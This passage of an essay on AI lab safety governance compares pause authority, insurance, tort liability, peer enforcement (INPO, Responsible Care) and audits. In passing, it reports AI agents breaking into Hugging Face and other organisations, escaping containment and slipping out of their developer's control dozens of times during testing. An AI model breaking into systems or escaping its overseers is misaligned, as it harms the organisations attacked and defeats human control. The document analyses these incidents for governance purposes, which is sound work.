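On one reading, the pauses show real authority. OpenAI stopped work on models it intended to sell while it was seeking investors. The halt of 7 August is the best evidence because it followed a test result. Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company acted the morning after it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) presented such stops as something the framework requires and the company would do again.

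Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign, but argued that a lab should pause until it meets a safety standard rather than for a fixed period (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). The September pause was better by that measure because OpenAI tied the restart to fixes and tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the August effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

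The other reading is that management acted after embarrassing incidents, under rules it can rewrite. Most of the halts followed a failure, and three followed failures that reached outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies its August measures were simply a reaction to the break-in. But on the day it announced the pause, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI says it needs to go beyond its current approach. Even so, the people bound by the rules also write them. Lehane concedes that frontier labs "largely set their own rules".

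It is also unclear how secure the safety staff are. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the team's framework produced its first Critical finding. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic's record can be read in the same two ways. In August it said that its commitment to scaling safely hadn't changed, and that its safeguards prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The same article says of both companies that "neither is stopping". Less than three weeks before its statement, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It suspended the tests involved, so it is willing to stop some work, but its claim that it had no need to pause looks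 optimistic.

The public facts fit both readings because, as far as anyone outside knows, the leaders agreed with every halt. Authority to stop work matters when the person who owns the schedule disagrees, and no lab has published such a case. A log of decisions could settle the question if it recorded:

- who first asked for each halt, when, and whom that person reports to;
- every request that managers refused, with the reason;
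- any halt that went ahead over the objection of the person responsible for the launch;
- what the safety staff wanted before work resumed, and what the company required in the end;
- any change to the rules while a decision under them was pending, and who proposed it;
- what job the person who asked for the halt held a year later.

In a lab's log of requests to halt work, the refused requests matter most. If the authority to stop work is real, the log would include some halts that went ahead despite opposition from a product or research leader. If management stops work only when it already wants to, the log would show halts clustered after public incidents, and earlier requests from safety staff that management did not act on. Counting halts would not distinguish the two cases, because a lab could stop often over small matters and never over a launch.

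Labs could show such a log to an auditor without publishing technical secrets. Much of this information about NASA's 2006 review is public. Two named officials said no, the administrator gave his reasons for going ahead, and both officials kept their jobs.

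## A party that pays for failure: insurers and courts

A lab that stops work loses money at once, but an accident costs it money only if one happens and somebody makes it pay. A safety practice is easier to keep up when some party has a financial reason to check that it works. That party has to bear the cost of harm, be able to tell safer conduct from less safe conduct, and charge more or refuse to deal when conduct is less safe. If an insurer can't tell careful clients from careless ones, it will charge both the same, so being careful won't lower a client's premium. Even an insurer that can tell them apart may charge both the same if it fears losing business to a cheaper rival.

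### Harvard's insurer

American malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s and early 1980s, and anaesthetists were among the worst affected. According to Stoelting, in *APSF History*, they made up 3% of physicians and drew 3% of malpractice claims but accounted for 12% of payouts. The average anaesthesia claim therefore cost about four times the overall average. These claims were expensive because a patient who goes without oxygen for several minutes may die or need care for life. Medical Economics' *Way lower malpractice rates* puts anaesthetists' share of claims higher, at nearly 8% in 1970, but also reports that the injuries were unusually severe.

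Most insurers and doctors' organisations responded by fighting claims and lobbying for limits on payouts. CRICO, which insures doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals, tried to prevent the injuries instead. The Harvard medical community owns CRICO, so the institutions that pay for its losses can also change how their doctors work. In the mid-1980s James Holzer, who ran CRICO's loss prevention, told the hospitals' anaesthesia chiefs that their losses were driving up premiums and asked them to deal with the causes.

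The chiefs set up the committee that wrote the Harvard monitoring standards, and CRICO gave the committee's chairman access to closed claims. Jeffrey Cooper, a member, explains in his PSQH letter, *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, that the committee kept the first standards modest because it expected influential older anaesthetists to resist and wanted to establish that there could be rules at all. It left out the pulse oximeter, a decision that almost split the committee.

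CRICO paid for the losses and could see from its files what caused them. In 1985 it influenced practice through a request to department heads, who could make rules for their own staff, rather than by charging careful anaesthetists lower premiums. A commercial insurer would have had less reason to try, because a hospital that became safer at the insurer's expense could switch to a cheaper insurer the following year.

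The price incentive came later, at the doctors' request. *Malpractice Insurance Carrier Provides Premium Incentive for Simulation-Based Training* (McCarthy and Cooper, 2007) describes how the chiefs asked for a discount for anaesthetists who practised emergencies in a simulator. CRICO offered 6% from 2001, required retraining every three years, and raised the discount to 19% in 2007. Cooper, in a later letter, put the discount at 35%, and the American College of Surgeons puts it at 63%. Some departments made the course a condition of working there. CRICO also introduced a discount for obstetricians, and a study linked their training to a drop of about half in malpractice claims.

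These discounts don't prove that the simulator prevents injuries. Suppose careful doctors have one claim per 100 years of practice and careless doctors have three. If only the careful ones attend the course, CRICO can correctly offer them a two-thirds discount even if the course teaches nothing, because an insurer can predict losses without knowing what causes them. McCarthy and Cooper acknowledge that CRICO had not tested its early data scientifically, and by 2007 CRICO was comparing participants with the relatively few anaesthetists who had not taken part. McCarthy was CRICO's chief executive and Cooper ran the simulation centre, so both had an interest in the programme.

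### What happened to premiums

In 1985 the average American anaesthetist paid $18,112 for malpractice insurance. By around 2005 the premium had fallen by about 37% after inflation, based on figures reported in Medical Economics. The specialty's share of payouts also fell, from 12% to roughly its share of the profession by the mid-1990s.

The share of payouts is the better evidence. Jury awards and legal limits on damages affect every specialty, so they mostly cancel out in a comparison of anaesthetists with other doctors. But one can't tell from the share which change in anaesthesia was responsible. Stoelting lists several from the same years, including machines that prevented accidental oxygen shut-off, better drugs, and a longer residency. Premiums changed at the same time as practice, and there was no comparison group.

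Premiums also fell across the country, although CRICO covered only Harvard's doctors. An insurer owned by hospitals may have helped get the first standards written, but anaesthetists elsewhere adopted similar standards without one.

### Why cyber insurance changed so little

Cyber insurance covers a company's costs after a data breach or a hack. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, interviewed people in government, insurance and other businesses and found that most insurers neither rewarded good security with better terms nor made it a condition of cover. Insurers had a reason to insist on better security, since they lose money when their clients' security is poor.

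One reason was that insurers had trouble telling good security from bad. They had little reliable data on losses and shared little of it, and attackers kept changing their methods. An insurer might conduct site visits and interviews before covering a large company, but ask a small one only four questions. Many insurers also scanned clients' networks from outside, but these scans show nothing about how staff behave and can raise false alarms.

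Price competition was the other reason. Suppose a small firm pays $2,000 a year for cover and has expected claims of $1,200. A proper inspection would cost $1,500 and cut the expected claims by 30%, or $360 a year. The insurer would recover its money if the firm stayed for five years, but a rival that skips inspections could offer a lower price at the first renewal. CRICO had much less of this problem because its clients were also its owners.

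*Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (Talesh, 2025) describes the staff training, vulnerability checks and consultations that insurers included with many policies to help prevent breaches. Risk managers told Talesh that fewer than 10% of buyers used these services, and a former broker called them a great marketing tool. After a breach, clients gladly used the lawyers and investigators the insurer supplied. Talesh calls the insurers symbolic regulators because their services reassure the public but do little for security. This is close to ritual compliance, except that many clients don't use the preventive services at all.

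One exception is Corvus, an American insurer that scanned its clients for the weaknesses ransomware gangs exploit and reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. The figure is the company's own, but the mechanism is believable because Corvus was looking for a known fault that a client could fix. Several of the interviews Talesh quotes date from 2019 or earlier, before ransomware losses pushed premiums up, so insurers may have become stricter since.

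### What AI labs can be sued for

An American hurt by an AI system generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the two main weaknesses in current law are this requirement and tight limits on punitive damages. Negligence is particularly hard to prove where nobody has settled what reasonable care is, as with training a model that might have harmful goals.

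Most known cases concern chatbots. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) covers lawsuits, with claims including wrongful death, which allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative. The Next Web (2026) reports that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

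State governments have used other legal theories. Florida sued first, and its suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) covers the October suits.

| Plaintiff | Date (2026) | Main legal theory | Conduct at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
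| Florida | June | Product liability and deception | Selling ChatGPT while concealing its risks |
| Eight states, including Arizona, Idaho and Kansas | October | Consumer protection | Harming children and misleading the public about safety testing |
| California | November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards |

The eight attorneys general allege that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety while the company undermined safety for profit. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. It also said that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the Hugging Face break-in.

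If the theory succeeds, a lab could owe money for decoupling, a gap between its published policy and its daily work. But a lab can close that gap either by testing more carefully or by promising less. Consumer protection law punishes false claims about safety but doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be, so the most candid labs could give prosecutors the most statements to use against them.

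California's suit also challenges how OpenAI tested its models, regardless of what the company said about the testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI left safeguards off its experimental models, missed signs weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped, and then learned of the attack from Hugging Face. No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details. A lawsuit can reveal information that a lab would not publish, though usually long after the event.

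Legal settlements can be large enough for a lab to notice. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, which also required stronger protections for children on its platforms. Such cases push companies hardest to reduce the harms that people already sue over. A lab worried about lawsuits has good reason to build a safer chatbot for teenagers, as OpenAI did that month, but much less reason to prevent a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet.

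### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered many AI losses by default. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. By September 2026 most policies still didn't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a warning that this omission could lead to disputed claims.

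Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to let them use. The broadest removes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability cover if they arise from generative AI. New cover has been slower to appear. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most businesses haven't bought AI-specific policies.

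John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also said there had been very few claims. This leaves insurers with the same shortage of loss data that they had in cyber insurance.

Most of this concerns businesses that use AI, not the labs. Still, an insurer that excludes AI from its coverage pays nothing when AI causes losses, so it has no reason to inspect AI systems. Labs can also insure themselves by paying losses out of their own funds. Harvard's hospitals did something similar through CRICO, but CRICO had its own staff and could compare claims from several hospitals. A lab that only covers its own losses has no separate party checking its work.

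### Harm larger than the company

Even a perfectly enforced duty to pay stops working when the harm exceeds what the company has. Let $A$ be the most a lab could pay, including its insurance, and $H$ the harm from a catastrophe. A safeguard that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by $\Delta p$ is worth

$$\Delta p \times \min(H, A)$$

to the lab, and $\Delta p \times H$ to everyone together.

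Suppose a lab could pay at most $100 billion in damages, and a catastrophe would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to society but only $100 million to the lab. On financial grounds, the lab would reject it at a price of $200 million, a fiftieth of its value to society. The lab would also pay nothing for a measure that halved the number of deaths, because it would be bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* uses the same death toll to argue that ordinary liability can't control uninsurable risks. A lab's leaders may have strong moral or personal reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but the threat of damages adds little to them.

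### Proposals to repair the incentive

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if no one could prove negligence. Courts would no longer have to decide which precautions a reasonable developer takes, but the developer still couldn't pay damages that exceed its assets.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes combining strict liability with compulsory insurance, as in nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit, for events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor labs, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules.

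The record of cyber insurance is an obvious objection to relying on insurers, but there are only a few frontier AI labs, and a thorough inspection of each would cost little compared with the very large premium it would pay. Lack of data would be a worse problem than in cyber insurance, since insurers would be pricing disasters that have never happened. They could probably judge a lab's containment by engineering standards, but not whether a model has harmful goals. Competing insurers might also relax their inspections to win customers, and if liability is capped, premiums won't reflect harm above the cap. Trout accepts that insurance can't replace regulation.

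*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for risks that no private insurer could cover. Each lab would pay a fee based on its estimated risk, and the fees would help fund safety research. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the labs, with scoring designed to reward honest answers. Because labs would pay before any disaster, the fee could affect their conduct even if a catastrophe left nobody to sue. But experts disagree enormously about these risks, and the fees could be no more accurate than their estimates.

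Weil would use punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. When a lab caused a small harm in a way that might have become a catastrophe, it would also pay for the larger risk it had taken. If $p$ is the yearly probability of the catastrophe and $n$ the expected number of related small incidents a year, the damages for each incident would be roughly

$$D = \frac{pH}{n}.$$

If a $10 trillion catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm, $pH$, is $1 billion a year. If a related incident happens every two years on average, the lab would owe $2 billion each time. If one happens only every 1,000 years, it would owe $1 trillion, ten times what it could pay. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the scheme deters only disasters that tend to come with smaller, more likely incidents.

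It could also encourage a lab to prevent the small incidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. Courts could reduce this danger by setting the highest damages where the precautions against a small incident would also prevent the catastrophe. Protecting disclosure seems harder. Anthropic searched its own records in 2026 and notified the organisations its models had broken into. A lab that expected to pay billions for each such discovery might search less carefully, unless the law also punished concealment or reduced the damages for incidents the lab reported promptly.

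Scholars also disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem of frontier AI. The caution of van der Merwe and colleagues seems justified for the largest risks, where Weil's remedy depends on warnings that may never come. Weil also accepts, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that a lab advancing the frontier can make its rivals hurry and take less care, and that courts couldn't properly hold that lab responsible for the harm its rivals then cause.

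## Enforcement by peers: nuclear power and chemicals

A careless company can harm its competitors as well as the public, for instance by provoking a ban that covers them all, so its competitors have a reason to restrain it. Under peer enforcement, firms in the same industry inspect one another and can penalise those that fall behind on safety.

The same trade association may enforce safety standards among its members, share best practice that they are free to ignore, and lobby outsiders for rules that suit them. The simplest way to recognise peer enforcement is to check whether any member has ever lost something because its peers found its safety poor.

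Nuclear power shows why sharing information about incidents matters and why it isn't enough. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had never heard about the Ohio event and made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. With a good warning system they could have known about it, but no warning system could have made a badly run plant act on what it learned.

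### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 released little radiation, but it hurt every company with a reactor. Regulators stopped granting operating licences for about a year, and utilities cancelled plants they had ordered. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American nuclear utility joined. The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry.

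Rees found that many utilities had been running reactors like coal plants, where it is often acceptable to run equipment until it breaks and then fix it. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he recruited many other veterans of the Navy's reactor programme. They brought detailed standards and blunt inspections, and they expected a named person to answer for each fault.

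An INPO evaluation works roughly like this:

1. About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends two weeks at the plant. Some are staff on loan from other utilities. They watch people work as well as reading records.
2. The team takes its findings to the plant's managers and then to the company's chief executive, who has to respond.
3. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the rating from the public.
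4. At a yearly meeting, INPO goes through the ratings in front of the industry's chief executives.

The confidentiality lets inspectors be frank. The meeting makes the rating hard to ignore, because an executive with a poor plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers, and most of them know enough about reactors to dismiss excuses.

The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Like the Harvard hospitals that own their insurer, the utilities pay for losses and can also change how the work is done.

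None of this was enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised it for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, kept promising improvements it didn't make. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then told the company's leaders that their recovery plan ignored the failings of senior management. The company's president and chief executive both soon left, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. INPO's opinion had become much harder to ignore once the NRC had closed the plant. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depends on the regulator behind it.

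Rees's title refers to the operators' shared fate, since each could lose its business because of an accident at another operator's plant. American law also makes them share some of the financial liability. If damages from a reactor accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every other reactor owner has to contribute, currently up to about $166 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

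The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Shutdowns are easy to count, but it is unclear how much of the decline INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience and had a strong commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

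INPO's inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the valve failure in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which began in 1989. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) attributes the program to the industry's poor public image. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, with no outside check and no penalty for doing badly.

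Lenox describes three problems that can arise in such a scheme. The whole industry bears much of the damage when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to leave the work to others (free riding). Firms with the most to hide may be the most eager to join (adverse selection), and they may then relax because membership already makes them look responsible (moral hazard). An Australian report, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), had identified collective action problems in Responsible Care early in the programme.

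The best-known test is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Many chemical firms did not belong to the association, so the researchers had a comparison group, which INPO lacks. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that they had sampled 1,500 companies and controlled for plant size and type of product (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). King and Lenox took each plant's reported toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996 from a federal register, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of that size and industry.

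Members were dirtier than comparable firms, which fits adverse selection. They also improved more slowly than non-members once the programme was running. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise a reduction. Suppose a member's plants went from 100 units to 70 while similar non-members went from 100 to 60. By the difference-in-differences formula,

$$E = (70 - 100) - (60 - 100) = +10,$$

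so the member did worse than the trend despite a 30% cut. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The study can't fully separate the effect of membership from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. If companies joined because they expected trouble cutting their emissions, they would have improved slowly anyway. Non-members may also have copied some of the codes, just as the English intensive care units waiting to join Matching Michigan may have started early. These doubts make it risky to conclude that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress, but the study still doesn't show that the program worked.

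The code had no sanctions and did little about pollution, but it may have prevented many accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, studied nearly 3,000 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. Their method corrects for which firms chose to join, but it assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution pushed firms into the programme without itself affecting accidents, which is debatable. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Firms may follow a voluntary code where it protects them but neglect it where it protects only other people.

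In the 2000s the association began to require independent certification of each member's management system. By then Basta was calling the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing features "remarkable" in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King takes some of the credit for the reform, citing a federal report that gave his research with Lenox a direct role. But as is usual with audits that check procedures, a firm could pass and still pollute more than its competitors.

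### What separated the two programmes

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every US nuclear utility | Members of one trade association |
| Who checked | Inspectors, including staff from other utilities | Each company checked itself |
| Who saw the results | The other chief executives | The association |
| Cost of doing badly | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, pressure on executives | Almost none |
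| Regulator behind it | Could close the plant | Enforced pollution and safety laws, apart from the codes |
| Effect of one firm's disaster on the rest | Direct, and partly written into law | Mostly through reputation |

No single row seems to be a sufficient explanation. Peach Bottom had inspections, ratings and embarrassed executives for years, and its operators still slept on duty. A powerful regulator already existed in March 1979 but didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The chemical companies had some shared fate, since they founded Responsible Care because of another company's disaster. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or think inherently unsafe. A shared bad reputation can evidently get a programme started without making companies comply.

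King's list of what effective programmes share combines several rows: coercion from activists or the threat of government regulation, impartial evaluation, third parties who check compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. INPO has most of these features. But the two industries differ in at least six ways, and a comparison of two cases can't show which differences mattered. The evidence is also uneven, because researchers compared Responsible Care members with non-members, while INPO's reputation rests on a before-and-after trend and Rees's account of how people behaved. INPO convincingly passes the test of changed behaviour, and it probably reduced harm too, though that effect hasn't been measured.

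### From the Frontier Model Forum to a standards authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint safety body, in July 2023. The Forum shares best practice by publishing guidance, supporting research and helping its members exchange information about threats. It publishes no ratings of its members and is not known to have penalized any of them for weak safeguards.

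OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer inspection in the summer of 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's released models and both published their findings, including unflattering ones. But the exercise was voluntary, neither lab inspected how the other trained or guarded its models, and bad results had no automatic consequences.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

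FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business because federal law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and reviews its penalties. The labs' plan no longer includes that government backing. Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined.

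*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that the draft order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and that the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the government's AI testing centre. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would help, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one to answer public worry.

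The labs hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched it or said what would happen to a member that broke the rules. President Trump said that companies signing a separate, voluntary White House accord would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but companies need penalties as well as standards to police each other.

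### Whether the labs share a fate

There is some evidence that an incident at one AI lab affects the others. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic suspended some of its own tests, and California's governor later proposed stricter incident reporting for every frontier developer. AI probably also fits Nash's description of an industry that people distrust. If a model caused a catastrophe on the scale some lab leaders fear, every lab would face the consequences.

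For anything smaller, AI companies are less closely tied to one another than nuclear utilities are. The state lawsuits of 2026, for example, named OpenAI but not its competitors. When Rees did his research, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without losing customers. AI labs sell similar products to the same people, so a lab that stops to repair its safeguards gives its rivals time to catch up.

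A simple model shows why this matters. Let $L$ be what a lab loses from a serious accident at a rival, for instance through a general halt to training, and $G$ what it gains as the rival's customers switch. If peer inspection lowers the yearly probability of such an accident by $\Delta p$ and costs the lab $c$ a year, the lab's net benefit is

$$\Delta p\,(L - G) - c.$$

If inspections cost a lab $30 million a year and cut its annual risk of a $5 billion loss by one percentage point, a lab that can't win its rival's customers comes out $20 million ahead each year. If it could expect to gain $3 billion from those customers, it would lose $10 million a year by taking part. The public's interest in the inspections is the same in both cases. Free riding further weakens the incentive to take part, since a lab can also hope that the others will pay for inspections without it.

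A law could tie labs more closely together by making every lab contribute to the damages from any lab's catastrophe, as reactor owners must. That would raise $L$ and give each lab a direct reason to monitor the others. It would also make careful labs pay for careless ones, so the careful labs would presumably first want the power to inspect and discipline the others.

### Can one lab penalise another?

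A lab can criticise a rival in public or decline to share research with it. Some companies have more leverage because they also fund and supply a rival. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and Microsoft has had a similar relationship with OpenAI. A supplier could in principle demand better safeguards, but none is known to have done so by threatening to withdraw. The labs also have no mutual insurer that could raise premiums for a member with weak safety practices.

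The regulator backing up peer enforcement is also weaker in AI. The federal centre that tests frontier models has nothing like the NRC's power to close a plant. It sits in the Commerce Department, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). If an AI standards authority found a case like Peach Bottom, it could tell the other labs and perhaps the public, but it could not rely on a regulator to shut the lab down.

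American antitrust law complicates any stronger penalty, because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a security flaw carries little antitrust risk. An agreement to delay the next generation of models looks more like a cartel limiting its output, and a joint refusal to deal with an unsafe lab looks like a boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, which had told its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas broker and had given him no reasons or hearing. The exchange was a recognised self-regulator, but no government agency had reviewed its action against him.

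OpenAI says it doesn't need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, but Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The proposal had reportedly gone into an annual defence bill by September, though Congress was unlikely to pass any AI measure before the end of the year, according to the same article.

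The exemption, as described, would make it easier for labs to warn one another, and the operators at Three Mile Island lacked such a warning. It would not clearly protect a decision to punish a lab. For that, the labs would probably need a public agency to approve the rules and hear appeals, as FINRA has. Without a government role, the planned authority has no regulator to act on its findings and less legal protection if it acts on them itself.

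### Do such bodies protect incumbents?

Companies that write the rules for their industry can use them to keep competitors out. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private standards association was about to approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later upheld a verdict against the largest steel producer in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), but by then the code had excluded plastic conduit for years.

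A standards body can have the same effect even if no one intends it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. 李 reports that people in the industry worry the authority would create a barrier to entry, particularly for developers who release their models openly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), although Meta is a large company with its own reasons to avoid rules written by its competitors.

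Supporters can reply that the rules need only apply above a capability threshold. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for an inspection, and a start-up building on someone else's model would be exempt. The plan seems to take this approach, since Meta and most open developers would be left out of the first round of assessments and included later if their models became capable enough. INPO had no outsiders to exclude, because every operator was a member.

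The reply works only if somebody trustworthy sets the threshold. Three companies that set it themselves could put it just low enough to catch a competitor, or choose tests that suit their own methods. They could also be too lenient and write standards that all three already meet. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that those who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them, and accuses developers of backsliding on their safety commitments over the past year. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026) similarly argues from banking and brokerage that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

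These are good reasons not to let the labs control the threshold or the penalties, but weaker reasons to do without peer inspectors, because few people outside the labs know enough to spot a badly run training programme by watching it for two weeks.

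## Outside checks: law and independent audit

Peer inspectors know the work, but they share an interest in keeping the industry's failings quiet. Outsiders, such as government inspectors and independent auditors, have less reason to go easy. An effective outside check has four parts:

- Access: the checker can see the evidence that bears on the hazard, including evidence the company would prefer to keep to itself.
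- Competence: the checker can tell good work from bad, which takes skilled people and a method they can apply.
- Independence from the payer: a bad finding doesn't cost the checker income, future business or a job.
- Consequence: a bad finding costs the company something or stops the work, whether or not its managers agree.

An audit can go ahead with any of these missing. In 2013 an inspector visited the blood-testing company Theranos in California and looked over a laboratory of ordinary commercial machines, but never saw the room downstairs that held the company's own unreliable devices (John Carreyrou, *Bad Blood*, 2018). Two clothing factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh had passed audits that covered working conditions but not the structure. The building collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen,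 about $52 million in 2000, over half of it for work other than the audit, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the industry's inspectors had access and skill, but the owner didn't act on their findings until the federal regulator closed the plant.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

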